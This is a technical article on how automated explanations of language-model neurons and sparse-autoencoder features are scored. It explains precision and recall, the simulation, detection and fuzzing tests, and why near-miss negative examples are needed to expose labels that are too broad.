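# Precision and Recall in Evaluating Neuron Explanations

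## What a neuron explanation claims and the two ways it can be wrong

A neuron explanation is a short text that describes which inputs activate a single neuron, or some comparably small part of a neural network. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as examples. Such explanations belong to mechanistic interpretability, which studies a trained network's internal parts to work out how it computes its outputs. Large language models have far too many parts for people to inspect by hand, so researchers now have other language models write the explanations. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2.

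An explanation written this way may well be wrong, which matters if people rely on it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) mentions safety assessments, bias detection and model editing as uses. Researchers therefore test explanations, mostly in one of two ways. They check whether the explanation predicts the neuron's activations on real text, or they have a language model write text that fits the explanation and check whether the neuron activates. As researchers usually run them, tests on real text detect explanations that are too narrow but miss those that are too broad, while tests on generated text do the reverse. Precision and recall, two quantities from statistics, make this difference exact.

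### Units, activations and labels

A *unit* is the part of the network being explained. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) count any scalar function of the input as a unit, so a unit gives one number per token or text. That number is the unit's *activation*. The simplest unit is a neuron, which in a language model is one intermediate dimension of a feed-forward layer, a layer that transforms each token's representation separately. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they activate on several unrelated kinds of text, which makes them hard to summarize in a phrase.

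Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find units that are easier to describe than neurons. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild the language model's activations from a few active components. In the design used in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), an encoder takes the vector of activations at one layer and computes a score for each component. It keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero. A decoder then adds up the directions of the remaining components, each weighted by its score, and training reduces the squared distance between this sum and the original vector. Each component, with its direction, is an SAE feature. The largest autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 has 16 million features.

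An activation is a number, whereas "the unit activates" is either true or false, so an evaluation needs a threshold. Many papers use zero. Huang and colleagues count a neuron as active whenever its activation is positive, and *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that runs SAEs on synthetic data, does the same for SAE features. Oikarinen and colleagues instead count the top fraction of a unit's activations as active, such as the top 5%, and choose the fraction using a small validation set of neurons. They add that it is hard to find one threshold that works well for all neurons. A phrase may also span several tokens with different activations, in which case Huang and colleagues use the largest.

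The short text that describes the unit is its *label*, used here interchangeably with "explanation". To get one, researchers run the model over a large corpus, record where the unit activates, and give a second language model some of those passages with the activating words marked. The research group EleutherAI published an open-source pipeline for SAE features in July 2024 that marks these words with double angle brackets. In one of its prompts, the marked phrases include "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the second model has to state what they have in common.

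This procedure can easily produce a label that is too broad. In its basic form, the prompt contains only passages on which the unit activates, so nothing in it rules out a label that also covers passages on which the unit stays inactive. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) makes this point about inspecting activating examples in general, which shows what a feature does but not what it fails to do. The choice of passages can also make a label too narrow. EleutherAI found that labels written from only the strongest activations didn't describe the unit across its whole range, and that labels written from a sample of all activations described the weaker ones better.

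### The claim under test

On the strongest reading, a label means that the unit activates on all texts that fit the label and on no others. Huang and colleagues use this reading. Their condition is that, for every input q in a test set, the activation a(q) is above zero if and only if q belongs to the set of strings the label describes.

That set rarely has sharp boundaries. Huang and colleagues give the example of the label "years between 2000 and 2003". It covers "2001", and presumably also "the year before 2002", but English usage is ambiguous about whether it covers 2000 and 2003 themselves. They decide that it does, and remark that explanations often need further explanation. In practice, a human rater or another language model has to judge whether each text fits, and these judgements need a cut-off, just as the activations do. Oikarinen and colleagues count a text as fitting when at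 least half of the raters say it does.

With both questions settled, every text in the test set falls into one of four cells.

| | Unit active | Unit inactive |
|---|---|---|
| **Text fits the label** | true positive | false positive |
| **Text does not fit the label** | false negative | true negative |

Here the label is the prediction and the activation is the truth. A false positive, which Huang and colleagues call a Type I error, is a text on which the label predicts an activation that does not happen. A false negative, which they call a Type II error, is a text that activates the unit when the label does not predict it.

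*Recall* is the share of the texts that activate the unit which fit the label:

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

*Precision* is the share of the texts that fit the label which activate the unit:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Each text that fits the label but doesn't activate the unit violates the "all" in "all and only" and lowers precision. The "only" fails when a text activates the unit without fitting the label, which lowers recall. Neither formula uses the true negatives, which are the texts that neither fit the label nor activate the unit. This is deliberate, because most units activate rarely and true negatives therefore make up nearly the whole corpus. A score that counted them as correct would be close to perfect for almost any label, including one that fits no text.

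A *broad* label has high recall but low precision, and a *narrow* label has high precision but low recall. Oikarinen and colleagues connect these errors to familiar problems with real neurons. If a polysemantic neuron activates on several concepts and the label names only one, the label is narrow. If a neuron activates only on flying birds, the label "birds" is broad because it omits the context. A label can also fail on both precision and recall. Huang and colleagues examined a GPT-2 neuron labeled "days of the week" that activated on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and that also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

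### A worked example: the word "stop"

The standard example comes from OpenAI's 2023 work. According to the contribution notes of Bills and colleagues, Leo Gao discovered a "don't stop" neuron and was the first on the team to notice that explanations were overly broad. Gao and colleagues later reported that the neuron activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", and that a label covering every "stop" still scored highly under the method of Bills and colleagues. EleutherAI gives the same example using an SAE feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The example below uses EleutherAI's feature with invented counts.

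Suppose a corpus has 100,000 contexts, each a short passage with at most one "stop", and the word occurs in 1,000 of them. The feature activates in only 200 contexts, which are all 120 that contain "don't stop" and all 80 that contain "won't stop".

Consider first the label "the word stop".

| "the word stop" | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| **Fits the label** | 200 | 800 |
| **Does not fit** | 0 | 99,000 |

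All 200 activating contexts contain "stop", so recall is 200/200 = 1. But 1,000 contexts fit the label and the feature activates in only 200 of them, so precision is 200/1,000 = 0.2. Someone relying on this label would expect the feature to activate in every context containing "stop", including "the bus stop", and would be wrong in four out of five of them.

The label "stop after don't" produces the other error.

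| "stop after don't" | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| **Fits the label** | 120 | 0 |
| **Does not fit** | 80 | 99,800 |

Here precision is 120/120 = 1, because the feature activates in every context that fits the label. Recall is 120/200 = 0.6, because the label leaves out the 80 contexts with "won't". A language model could easily produce this label if the passages in its prompt all happened to contain "don't". The label "stop after don't or won't" has precision and recall of 1.

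Neither precision nor recall is worth much alone, because a useless label can maximize either one. The label "any text" has perfect recall for every unit, but its precision for the "stop" feature is 200/100,000 = 0.002, which is the feature's activation frequency (the share of the corpus on which it is active). A label that only quotes one of the 200 activating contexts has perfect precision but a recall of 0.005. This is why it is useful to measure both for the same label, and to use scores such as F1, their harmonic mean.

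Precision and recall also depend on the activation threshold. Suppose a stricter threshold left only 100 of the 200 contexts active. "The word stop" would keep its recall of 1, but its precision would fall from 0.2 to 0.1. Raising the threshold can never raise a label's precision, because the number of texts that fit the label stays fixed while the number of those texts that activate the feature cannot increase. Recall can rise or fall, but it will often rise, since EleutherAI observes that weak activations tend to be less related to the concept a feature seems to represent. Two papers that use different thresholds may therefore report different precision for the same label on the same unit.

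### The same quantities under other names

Some papers swap the definitions of "precision" and "recall" used here, depending on whether they treat the unit's activation or the presence of the concept as the truth. In the tables above, the label predicts the activation, which is the truth. Oikarinen and colleagues call this the simulation framing and give the alternative in an appendix. The alternative treats the unit as a classifier that detects a concept, with the presence of the concept as the truth. The four counts do not change, but false positives and false negatives swap names, so precision in one framing is recall in the other. F1 is the same in both. Oikarinen and colleagues regard the choice as arbitrary and note that published work has used both framings, which has led to conflicting definitions.

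Papers that evaluate SAEs rather than labels tend to treat the unit as the classifier. *SynthSAEBench* scores each SAE feature on how well it detects the best-matching true feature, which is known because the data are synthetic. *A is for Absorption* (2024) uses SAE features to detect the first letter of a word, and reports that SAEs with few active features per input tend to learn features with high precision and low recall. In the terms used above, "words that begin with S" would be a broad label for such a feature, because nearly everything that activates it begins with S but many words that begin with S do not activate it. A reader who mistook the feature's precision and recall for the label's would conclude that the label was narrow and try to widen it, which would make it worse.

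*Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering*, a July 2024 note from Anthropic's interpretability group by Turner, Jermyn and Batson, uses another pair of names. It defines specificity as the likelihood that a concept is present given that the feature fires, and sensitivity as the likelihood that the feature fires given that the concept is present. Specificity in this sense is the label's recall, and sensitivity is the label's precision.

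| | Label as prediction | Unit as classifier | Turner and colleagues | "the word stop" | "stop after don't" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of activating texts that fit the label** | recall | precision | specificity | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Share of fitting texts that activate the unit** | precision | recall | sensitivity | 0.2 | 1 |

"Specificity" can also be confusing because in medical statistics it means the share of true negatives among all cases without the condition. For "stop after don't", 99,800 of the 99,880 contexts that do not fit the label are inactive, so the medical definition gives 0.999, while the definition of Turner and colleagues gives 0.6. The medical figure is so high because it includes the many contexts that neither fit the label nor activate the unit, which would also inflate a count of correct predictions.

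"Sensitivity" sometimes describes the unit itself rather than its label. Tian and colleagues use "feature sensitivity" for the probability that a feature activates on texts similar to its known activating examples, and they measure it without writing a description of the feature. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) uses the term for whether a feature stays active when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. A unit can do badly on either measure however good its label is.

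From here on, recall means the share of activating texts that fit the label, and precision means the share of fitting texts that activate the unit, even where a source uses different names. Huang and colleagues use this convention, and it suits this subject because the label is what is being tested. "Feature sensitivity" keeps the meaning Tian and colleagues gave it.

Tests on real and generated text both concern what activates a unit. How the unit affects the model's output is a separate claim. OpenAI's announcement of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences.

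## Scoring an explanation on real text

To test a label on real text, researchers record the unit's activations on passages from a corpus, then give the passages and the label to a language model. Without seeing the activations, the model uses the label to predict something about them. In *simulation*, it predicts the unit's activation on every token. In *detection*, it decides which passages activate the unit, and in *fuzzing*, it decides whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate it. The choice of passages matters at least as much as the choice of task, because it determines which errors the score can reveal.

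### Simulation

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation in 2023 to score their labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They used 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from the model's training data, according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023). For each neuron, GPT-4 received the five excerpts with the highest activations, with the activation listed beside each token, and wrote a label. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then received the label and some new excerpts without activations, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 when the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real values, and near 0 when the two are unrelated.

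Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give two reasons why random excerpts alone make a poor test. Neurons tend to activate so rarely that a random sample may contain hardly any activations, and a polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation that covers the few it does contain. For these reasons, Bills and colleagues also reported *top-and-random* scores, for which the simulator works on a mixture of random excerpts and the excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly (five of each, according to Huang and colleagues). Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, call this method the standard in the literature. They say it reduces the variance of the score with little compute but biases the score towards strong activations.

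Most labels scored poorly. Bills and colleagues found labels that scored at least 0.8 for over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, and took such a score to mean that the label accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". Atkinson and Feucht report that the average score in layer 10 was 0.147.

A correct label can still get a low score, because simulation requires a lot of detail. Paulo and colleagues describe an SAE feature whose label, about URLs with query parameters, scored only 0.19 on simulation but 0.97 on fuzzing. The simulator had to predict which parts of each URL would activate the feature, which the label did not specify. Paulo and colleagues argue that SAE features rarely need so much detail. Such a feature is inactive almost everywhere, so predicting its average activation when it should be active, and zero otherwise, would capture most of the variance. On this view,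 a label should work as a yes-or-no classifier, which is how detection and fuzzing score it.

### Detection and fuzzing

To build a detection test, EleutherAI sorts a feature's activating passages by activation strength and divides them into deciles. It draws five passages from each decile and adds 20 random passages on which the feature is inactive. The scorer, also a language model, reads the label with five shuffled passages at a time and answers 1 or 0 for each. Paulo and colleagues use a larger sample of ten passages from each decile and 100 non-activating ones.

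EleutherAI reports the result as *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of activating passages that the scorer accepts and the share of inactive passages that it rejects. Averaging prevents the 50 activating passages from outweighing the 20 inactive ones, and a scorer that guesses will get about 0.5. If the scorer applies the label correctly, the first share is the label's recall. The second is specificity, as the term is used in medicine, not precision.

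The scorer also has to decide what the label covers. One worked example in Paulo and colleagues' detection prompt has the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". In the sample answer, a passage that names a tackle and a guard counts as a match but one that names a defensive end does not, although the label gives no clear reason to treat them differently.

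Fuzzing tests the label on individual tokens. EleutherAI draws seven activating passages from each decile, 70 in all. In five of the seven, it marks the tokens that activate the feature. In the other two, it marks randomly chosen tokens that do not, as many as the average number of marked tokens per passage. The scorer must identify the passages with the right tokens marked. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE features with their labels and scores, describes a version that puts the wrong marks in passages that do not activate the feature. This is probably easier, because the scorer can use the topic of the passage to tell whether the marks are right.

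Running both tests on the same label can be useful. Paulo and colleagues examined a feature whose label, which begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. When the scorer saw the active words marked in phrases such as "this is needed", it correctly accepted them. Without the marks, it rejected the same kind of sentence and accepted others with ordinary linking verbs on which the feature was inactive. The label described the tokens well enough but was too vague about the context.

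The original version of fuzzing had a more basic problem. EleutherAI looked at individual features and found that detection and fuzzing largely agreed on activating passages, but fuzzing "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples". A scorer that accepted every marking would get a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and a plain accuracy of 50/70, or 0.71, whatever the label. EleutherAI suspects that the task is too hard for the scorer, and finds this concerning because randomly chosen tokens ought to be easy to reject.

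In later work by Paulo and colleagues, the median fuzzing score was 0.76 for real labels and 0.51 for labels assigned at random, so the failure cannot have been total there. The detection medians were almost the same, at 0.74 and 0.51. Still, a high fuzzing score is better evidence that a label fits the active tokens than that it rules out the others.

### Cost and agreement with simulation

Cost was a major reason to look for alternatives to simulation. In July 2024 EleutherAI estimated that detection or fuzzing would cost $125 per million features with GPT-4o mini, against $4,700 for simulation. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet the figures were $2,540 and $96,000. Simulation is about 38 times as expensive in both cases. The absolute figures are low because they appear to cover only five passages per feature, the number in one prompt. Paulo and colleagues later published estimates for 100 passages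 per feature:

| Test | Input tokens per feature | Llama 70b, per 100,000 features | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detection** | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| **Fuzzing** | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| **Simulation, all tokens at once** | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| **Simulation, token by token** | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

All-at-once simulation needs the simulator's probabilities for the tokens in its own prompt, which providers of the leading closed models do not supply. Lee and colleagues therefore could not use GPT-4 as a simulator and used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct instead. Simulating token by token avoids the problem but costs around 30 times as much as detection or fuzzing. Scoring all 16 million features of the largest autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained would cost about $94,000 by detection with Llama 70b, and about $3 million by token-by-token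 simulation.

EleutherAI averaged each label's detection and fuzzing scores, which take less compute than simulation, and found that the averages had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation scores. It treated this only as a sanity check and did not regard simulation as the truth. Paulo and colleagues compared the two tests with simulation separately across 800 labels and found a correlation of 0.74 for fuzzing but only 0.46 for detection. This gap is expected, since simulation and fuzzing both depend on picking out the right tokens, while detection depends on picking out the right passages. Fuzzing is therefore a reasonable substitute for simulation when compute is limited, but detection measures something different.

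### Current practice

Detection has become the usual test for comparing SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran the eight metrics of their benchmark, *SAEBench*, on more than 200 SAEs. To measure interpretability, they had a language model predict which sequences activate a feature, an approach they call a standard judging framework. In the December 2024 release, they used GPT-4o mini as the judge and described the test as similar to EleutherAI's detection score.

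SAEBench uses a much smaller sample than EleutherAI. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), which uses SAEBench to compare SAEs, describes the procedure. For each feature, SAEBench collects 29 windows of 21 tokens: 12 around the feature's highest peaks, 7 drawn with probability proportional to activation, and 10 at random. The model that writes the label gets 10 of the peak windows and 5 of the weighted ones. The scorer gets the remaining 4, mixed with the 10 random windows. A window counts as active if any activation in it exceeds 1% of the highest value in the peak windows. The score is the share of the 14 windows that the scorer judges correctly.

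The SAEBench score is plain accuracy, so a scorer that rejected every window would usually get 10 out of 14, or 0.71. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.5. An SAEBench score of 0.75 is therefore much less impressive than a balanced accuracy of 0.75, and the two are not directly comparable.

The other tests remain in use. Neuronpedia lists fuzzing among its score types. *NeuronScope* (2026), a method for explaining polysemantic neurons, drafts labels from the text with the highest activations and scores them by how well they predict activations on held-out data. Bills and colleagues used a similar approach in 2023.

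### Why broad labels pass

The simplest way to test a label on real text is to show people the passages that activate the unit most strongly and ask whether the label fits. The unit is active on every passage they see, so each one is either a true positive or a false negative, and the test estimates only recall.

Human ratings can have this limitation even when the raters are careful. In a study by Lee and colleagues, five of its authors rated labels while looking at the neuron's activations, without knowing which prompt had produced each label. For neurons that had done fairly well under OpenAI's scoring, the labels that GPT-4 wrote with OpenAI's original prompt averaged 4.4 out of 5. Labels from the same prompt for the same class of neurons averaged only 0.23 on simulation. Recognizing that a label fits the activations on display is much easier than predicting them from the label.

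Paulo and colleagues also collected human ratings, on a four-point scale whose top option was "Explanation describes the activation of the tokens". This wording seems to assume that the passage contains an activation. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. These correlations are encouraging, but if the raters saw only active passages, the correlations are not evidence that any of the tests penalizes broad labels.

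Random passages ought to fix this, because a broad label should lead the scorer to accept some passages that do not activate the unit. The trouble is that random passages seldom contain the concept. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that activates only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Let n be the share of texts in the corpus that contain "2001". A single random text has no "2001" with probability 1 − n, and five independent ones all lack it with probability (1 − n)^5. The chance that a top-and-random sample with five random texts includes at least one counterexample is therefore

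1 − (1 − n)^5 ≈ 5n

The approximation works for small n because the remaining terms contain n² or higher powers. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of samples, the label can get a perfect simulation score even though Huang and colleagues put its precision at only 0.5.

In the worked example, 800 of the "stop" feature's 99,800 inactive contexts contain "stop", so n is about 0.008. Five random inactive contexts would include at least one "stop" about 4% of the time. With the 20 that EleutherAI uses for detection, the chance is 1 − (1 − 0.008)^20, or about 15%.

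So a scorer that applied "the word stop" correctly would give it a perfect score in 85% of detection tests. Across all tests, the scorer would accept every activating passage and reject an average of 99.2% of the inactive ones, for an expected balanced accuracy of (1 + 0.992)/2 = 0.996. The table compares this with other labels for the same feature. It also shows the expected accuracy on SAEBench's 14 windows if the four active ones were a fair sample of the feature's activations.

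| Label | Precision | Recall | Detection, balanced accuracy | SAEBench, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"stop after don't or won't"** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **"the word stop"** | 0.2 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| **"stop after don't"** | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| **"any text"** | 0.002 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 |

Low precision lowers the detection score of "the word stop" by only 0.004, while lower recall lowers the score of "stop after don't" by 0.2, fifty times as much. Someone who picked labels by detection score would reliably prefer the broader label, "the word stop".

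Fuzzing would not help here. In EleutherAI's original version, all the passages come from the feature's activating contexts, and in this example each of those contains exactly one "stop". The correct marks are always on "stop" and the incorrect marks are always on other words, so the explanation "the word stop" would get a perfect score.

Adding more random passages doesn't help much either. With the 100 inactive passages that Paulo and colleagues use, the chance of including at least one "stop" rises to about 55%, but each mistake then lowers the score less, and the expected balanced accuracy is still 0.996. A detection test needs near-miss negatives, such as inactive passages that contain "stop".

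When a scorer applies a broad label correctly, it loses balanced accuracy equal to only half the share of inactive text that the label covers. Detection therefore catches labels that cover a large part of the corpus, such as "any text" or the label about linking verbs, which occur in many random sentences. But a rare feature's label can be very imprecise even if it covers little of the corpus. Suppose a feature is active in 0.1% of contexts, and its label fits all of these but also fits 10% of the corpus. Only 1 in 100 contexts that fit the label activates the feature, a precision of 0.01, but the label's expected balanced accuracy is still 0.95. Paulo and colleagues report that most features are even rarer, active in less than 0.1% of their data, and expect the problem to get worse as larger SAEs learn rarer and more specific features.

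Paulo and colleagues also write that detection measures both precision and recall because it includes non-activating contexts. This is true only of precision within the test sample, which can be very different from precision in the corpus. In EleutherAI's detection test, 50 of the 70 passages are active, compared with one context in 500 in the corpus of the "stop" example. On this test, the explanation "the word stop" would produce 50 true positives and an average of 0.16 false positives, so its precision would be about 0.997 in the sample, compared with 0.2 in the corpus. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that random inactive contexts cannot show whether a feature activates on a token in general or only in a particular context.

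### Strong and weak activations

Real-text scoring is much better at detecting narrow labels, but only if the activating passages include weak activations. Suppose the "stop" feature activates more strongly after "don't" than after "won't". The 120 contexts with "don't" then fill the top six deciles, and a model given only the strongest 20 contexts will probably write "stop after don't". If the test also uses only the strongest contexts, this label will have a recall of 1. Drawing five contexts from each decile instead gives 30 with "don't" and 20 with "won't", so the measured recall falls to its true value of 0.6.

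EleutherAI compared several ways to choose the passages from which a model writes the label. It used the top 10, 20 or 40 passages, a sample of 20 or 40 from the top 200, a random sample of 10, 20 or 40 from all activating passages, and a mixture of 20 from the top 200 with 20 from the whole range. For GPT-2 features, labels written from only the top passages did worse on both detection and fuzzing than labels written from the whole range. Paulo and colleagues found the same for a larger model, Gemma 2 9b. Labels from the top passages were better at rejecting inactive text, but their accuracy dropped faster as the activations became weaker. They point out that a test on only the strongest passages would not have shown this effect.

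One example is a feature that activates most strongly on passages about buffers. Given only these passages, the model wrote a label about things that separate or protect one thing from another. Given passages sampled from the whole range of activation strengths, it wrote a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The broader label scored 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.74 for the narrower one.

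Wider sampling does not always produce a better label, though. For another feature, the strongest passages led to a label about food, often leftovers, which scored 0.89 on detection. The sample from the whole range led to a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. It therefore makes sense to write a label from each sample and test both labels on the whole range.

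SAEBench does this only in part. Two of its four active test windows are peaks, and it draws the other two at random, favoring strong activations. If "won't stop" produced the weaker activations, "stop after don't" would usually score higher than the 0.89 in the table above.

How much this matters depends on the unit. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports that a neuron's effect on the network's output is spread quite evenly across all inputs, so a label that fits only the highest activations leaves out most of what the neuron does. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen (2026) suggests that highly activating inputs may be enough to describe SAE features, because they are more monosemantic than neurons, meaning that each is more likely to represent a single concept. This is a conjecture, but it fits with EleutherAI's observation that weak activations tend to be less related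 to a feature's apparent concept. Researchers can test a label without settling this question first. EleutherAI plots its scores separately for each decile, which shows how far down the range a label still holds.

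## Choosing non-activating text that exposes a broad label

Random inactive passages seldom show that a label such as "the word stop" is too broad, so a detection test needs *near-miss negatives*, which resemble activating text but do not activate the unit. Many papers call these hard negatives. For the "stop" feature, they include the 800 contexts in which "stop" appears without "don't" or "won't", such as "the bus stop".

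Suppose all 20 inactive passages in EleutherAI's detection test came from these 800 contexts. A scorer that applied "the word stop" correctly would accept all 50 activating passages and all 20 inactive ones. Balanced accuracy would fall from 0.996 to (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, even though the label and the feature hadn't changed. "Stop after don't" would still score 0.8 because it matches none of the inactive passages. Someone choosing labels by this score would now prefer the narrow label.

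A keyword search is enough to find near misses for "the word stop". But many labels describe a topic or context that no single word identifies, so researchers have looked for more general methods.

### Passages that activate similar features

One method uses the SAE itself to find near misses. A large SAE often divides a concept among several features with related meanings, which researchers call *feature splitting*. An SAE with a feature for "don't stop" might have another for places where buses stop, and passages that activate the second would be good near misses for the first. EleutherAI finds such features by measuring the cosine similarity between decoder directions, which is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. For each feature, EleutherAI takes the ten most similar features and uses the passages that activate them most strongly as negatives in a detection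 test.

Balanced accuracy fell from over 80% to roughly chance. It rose again when EleutherAI used less similar features, as one would expect if the labels captured the general subject but not the finer distinctions.

This result probably exaggerates the problem, because similar features often activate on the same passages and EleutherAI did not filter out the overlap. Some of the "negatives" may therefore have activated the original feature, and a scorer using a correct label would lose points for accepting them. If a share c of the negatives were really active, a perfect label would get a balanced accuracy of 1 − c/2, or 0.75 if half were active. It would score 0.5 only if every negative were active, so overlap alone is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

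In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) use the same idea but require the original feature to be inactive. For each feature, they collect up to 50 activating examples from across its range of activation strengths, up to 50 random inactive examples, and up to 50 harder inactive examples on which a feature with a similar decoder direction activates. One language model writes the label from a separate set of articles. A second model uses the label to estimate how likely the feature is to activate on each example.

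They report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen activating example gets higher odds than a randomly chosen inactive one. Guessing scores 0.5 on both AUROC and balanced accuracy, but the two scores are not interchangeable because AUROC does not need a cut-off between "yes" and "no".

The table shows the average AUROC for 100 randomly chosen SAE features in each of eight language models. In the first two columns of scores, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote the labels and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct scored them. In the last two, the two models swapped roles.

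| Model | Qwen labels, random negatives | Qwen labels, harder negatives | Mistral labels, random negatives | Mistral labels, harder negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2** | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| **Pythia-160M** | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.638 |
| **Pythia-1.4B** | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| **Pythia-6.9B** | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| **Qwen-2.5-7B** | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
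| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
| **Gemma-2-2B** | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| **Gemma-2-9B** | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |
| **Average** | 0.792 | 0.677 | 0.757 | 0.679 |

Harder negatives lowered the score in every case, by an average of 0.115 for Qwen's labels and 0.078 for Mistral's. On random negatives, Qwen's labels for Gemma-2-9B scored 0.08 higher than its labels for GPT-2, but on harder negatives they scored slightly lower. Qwen's labels also lost their advantage over Mistral's on harder negatives.

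These scores are still well above chance, unlike EleutherAI's. Filtering out active examples presumably helped. The size of the SAEs may matter too. Delisle and Tan trained a GPT-2 SAE with 3,072 features, whereas EleutherAI worked mainly with one that has about 131,000. In a larger SAE, a feature's nearest neighbors are likely to be closer in meaning and therefore harder to tell apart.

A low score on near misses does not prove that a label is broad, because the scorer may misapply a correct label when the passages are very similar. For a label such as "stop after don't or won't", a simple text search can check the scorer's answers. For a vaguer label, a person needs to read a sample of the disputed passages.

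### Similar sentences and edited text

Another approach is to search for sentences that resemble the activating ones, usually with an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a vector so that sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors. EleutherAI suggested this in 2024 and also proposed using embeddings of the labels. Searching with the activating text finds passages that are easy to confuse with it, but searching with the label is a more direct way to look for false positives because it finds passages the label is likely to cover.

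Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, use similarity to find close negative sentences and test labels against them. They argue that existing methods produce labels that are too broad and ignore polysemanticity. Their own labels consist of separate components, which suits features with more than one meaning. For example, a label for a feature that activates on both "buffer" and the name "Buffy" could have one component for each, instead of one vague phrase for both.

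Ma and colleagues also revise their labels repeatedly, using a tree-based method that can keep several versions of a label under consideration, so one bad revision need not spoil later ones. They report that the component format and the tree-based method improved the quality of explanations, and that the close negatives exposed biases in existing interpretability methods. False positives are particularly useful for revision because they give the labeling model specific cases to exclude. For example, if "the bus stop" does not activate the feature, the model can narrow the label by adding "after don't or won't".

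Researchers can also make near misses by editing text that activates the unit. EleutherAI suggests replacing the activating tokens with synonyms that do not activate it, to check whether the label identifies the right tokens. It also suggests keeping those tokens and rewriting the context with a masked language model, which fills in hidden words. For example, changing "we won't stop" to "we will stop" would produce a near miss for the label "the word stop". Researchers have to run each edited passage through the original model, because the unit may still activate. If it does, the passage belongs with the positives and may show that the label is too narrow.

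EleutherAI used a cruder form of editing to find features that don't depend on context. It selected features with at most 20 different tokens among the top 80% of their activations. It then placed each of these tokens among 19 random ones, twice per token, and measured how often the feature still activated. In GPT-2's earlier layers, a substantial share of the features did not depend on context. The "stop" feature should stay inactive in this test, because "don't" or "won't" will almost never come before "stop" among random tokens. That would be evidence against "the word stop" as its label, but weaker evidence than a natural counterexample, since a feature might also stay inactive because random tokens don't resemble ordinary text.

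More elaborate edits can test labels for abstract behavior. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) test features that seem to represent reasoning by inserting tokens into text and having a language model construct counterexamples. In a later version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (ICML 2026), some variants of strongly activating reasoning traces suppress the feature. If such a variant still contains reasoning, it is a false positive for the label "reasoning". The paper concludes that, in the settings it studied, SAE features may follow simpler patterns that merely occur alongside reasoning.

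### Why the choice of negatives limits comparison

The detection score of a broad label depends on how many near misses the test contains. If k of the 20 inactive passages contain "stop", the label "the word stop" has a balanced accuracy of 1 − k/40. It scores higher than "stop after don't" when k is below eight, the same (0.8) when k is eight, and lower when k is above eight. Scores from tests with different negatives are therefore not comparable, even if both tests are called detection and report balanced accuracy.

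Delisle and Tan's results show how this can affect a conclusion about SAEs. In many language models, a few extremely large activation values make one direction account for most of the variance, and a standard SAE uses many features to reconstruct that direction. Delisle and Tan propose *bypass*, which removes the direction before training the SAE and adds it back to the output. To see whether bypass makes features easier to explain, they compared the 100 features in each SAE whose removal most damaged the language model's predictions.

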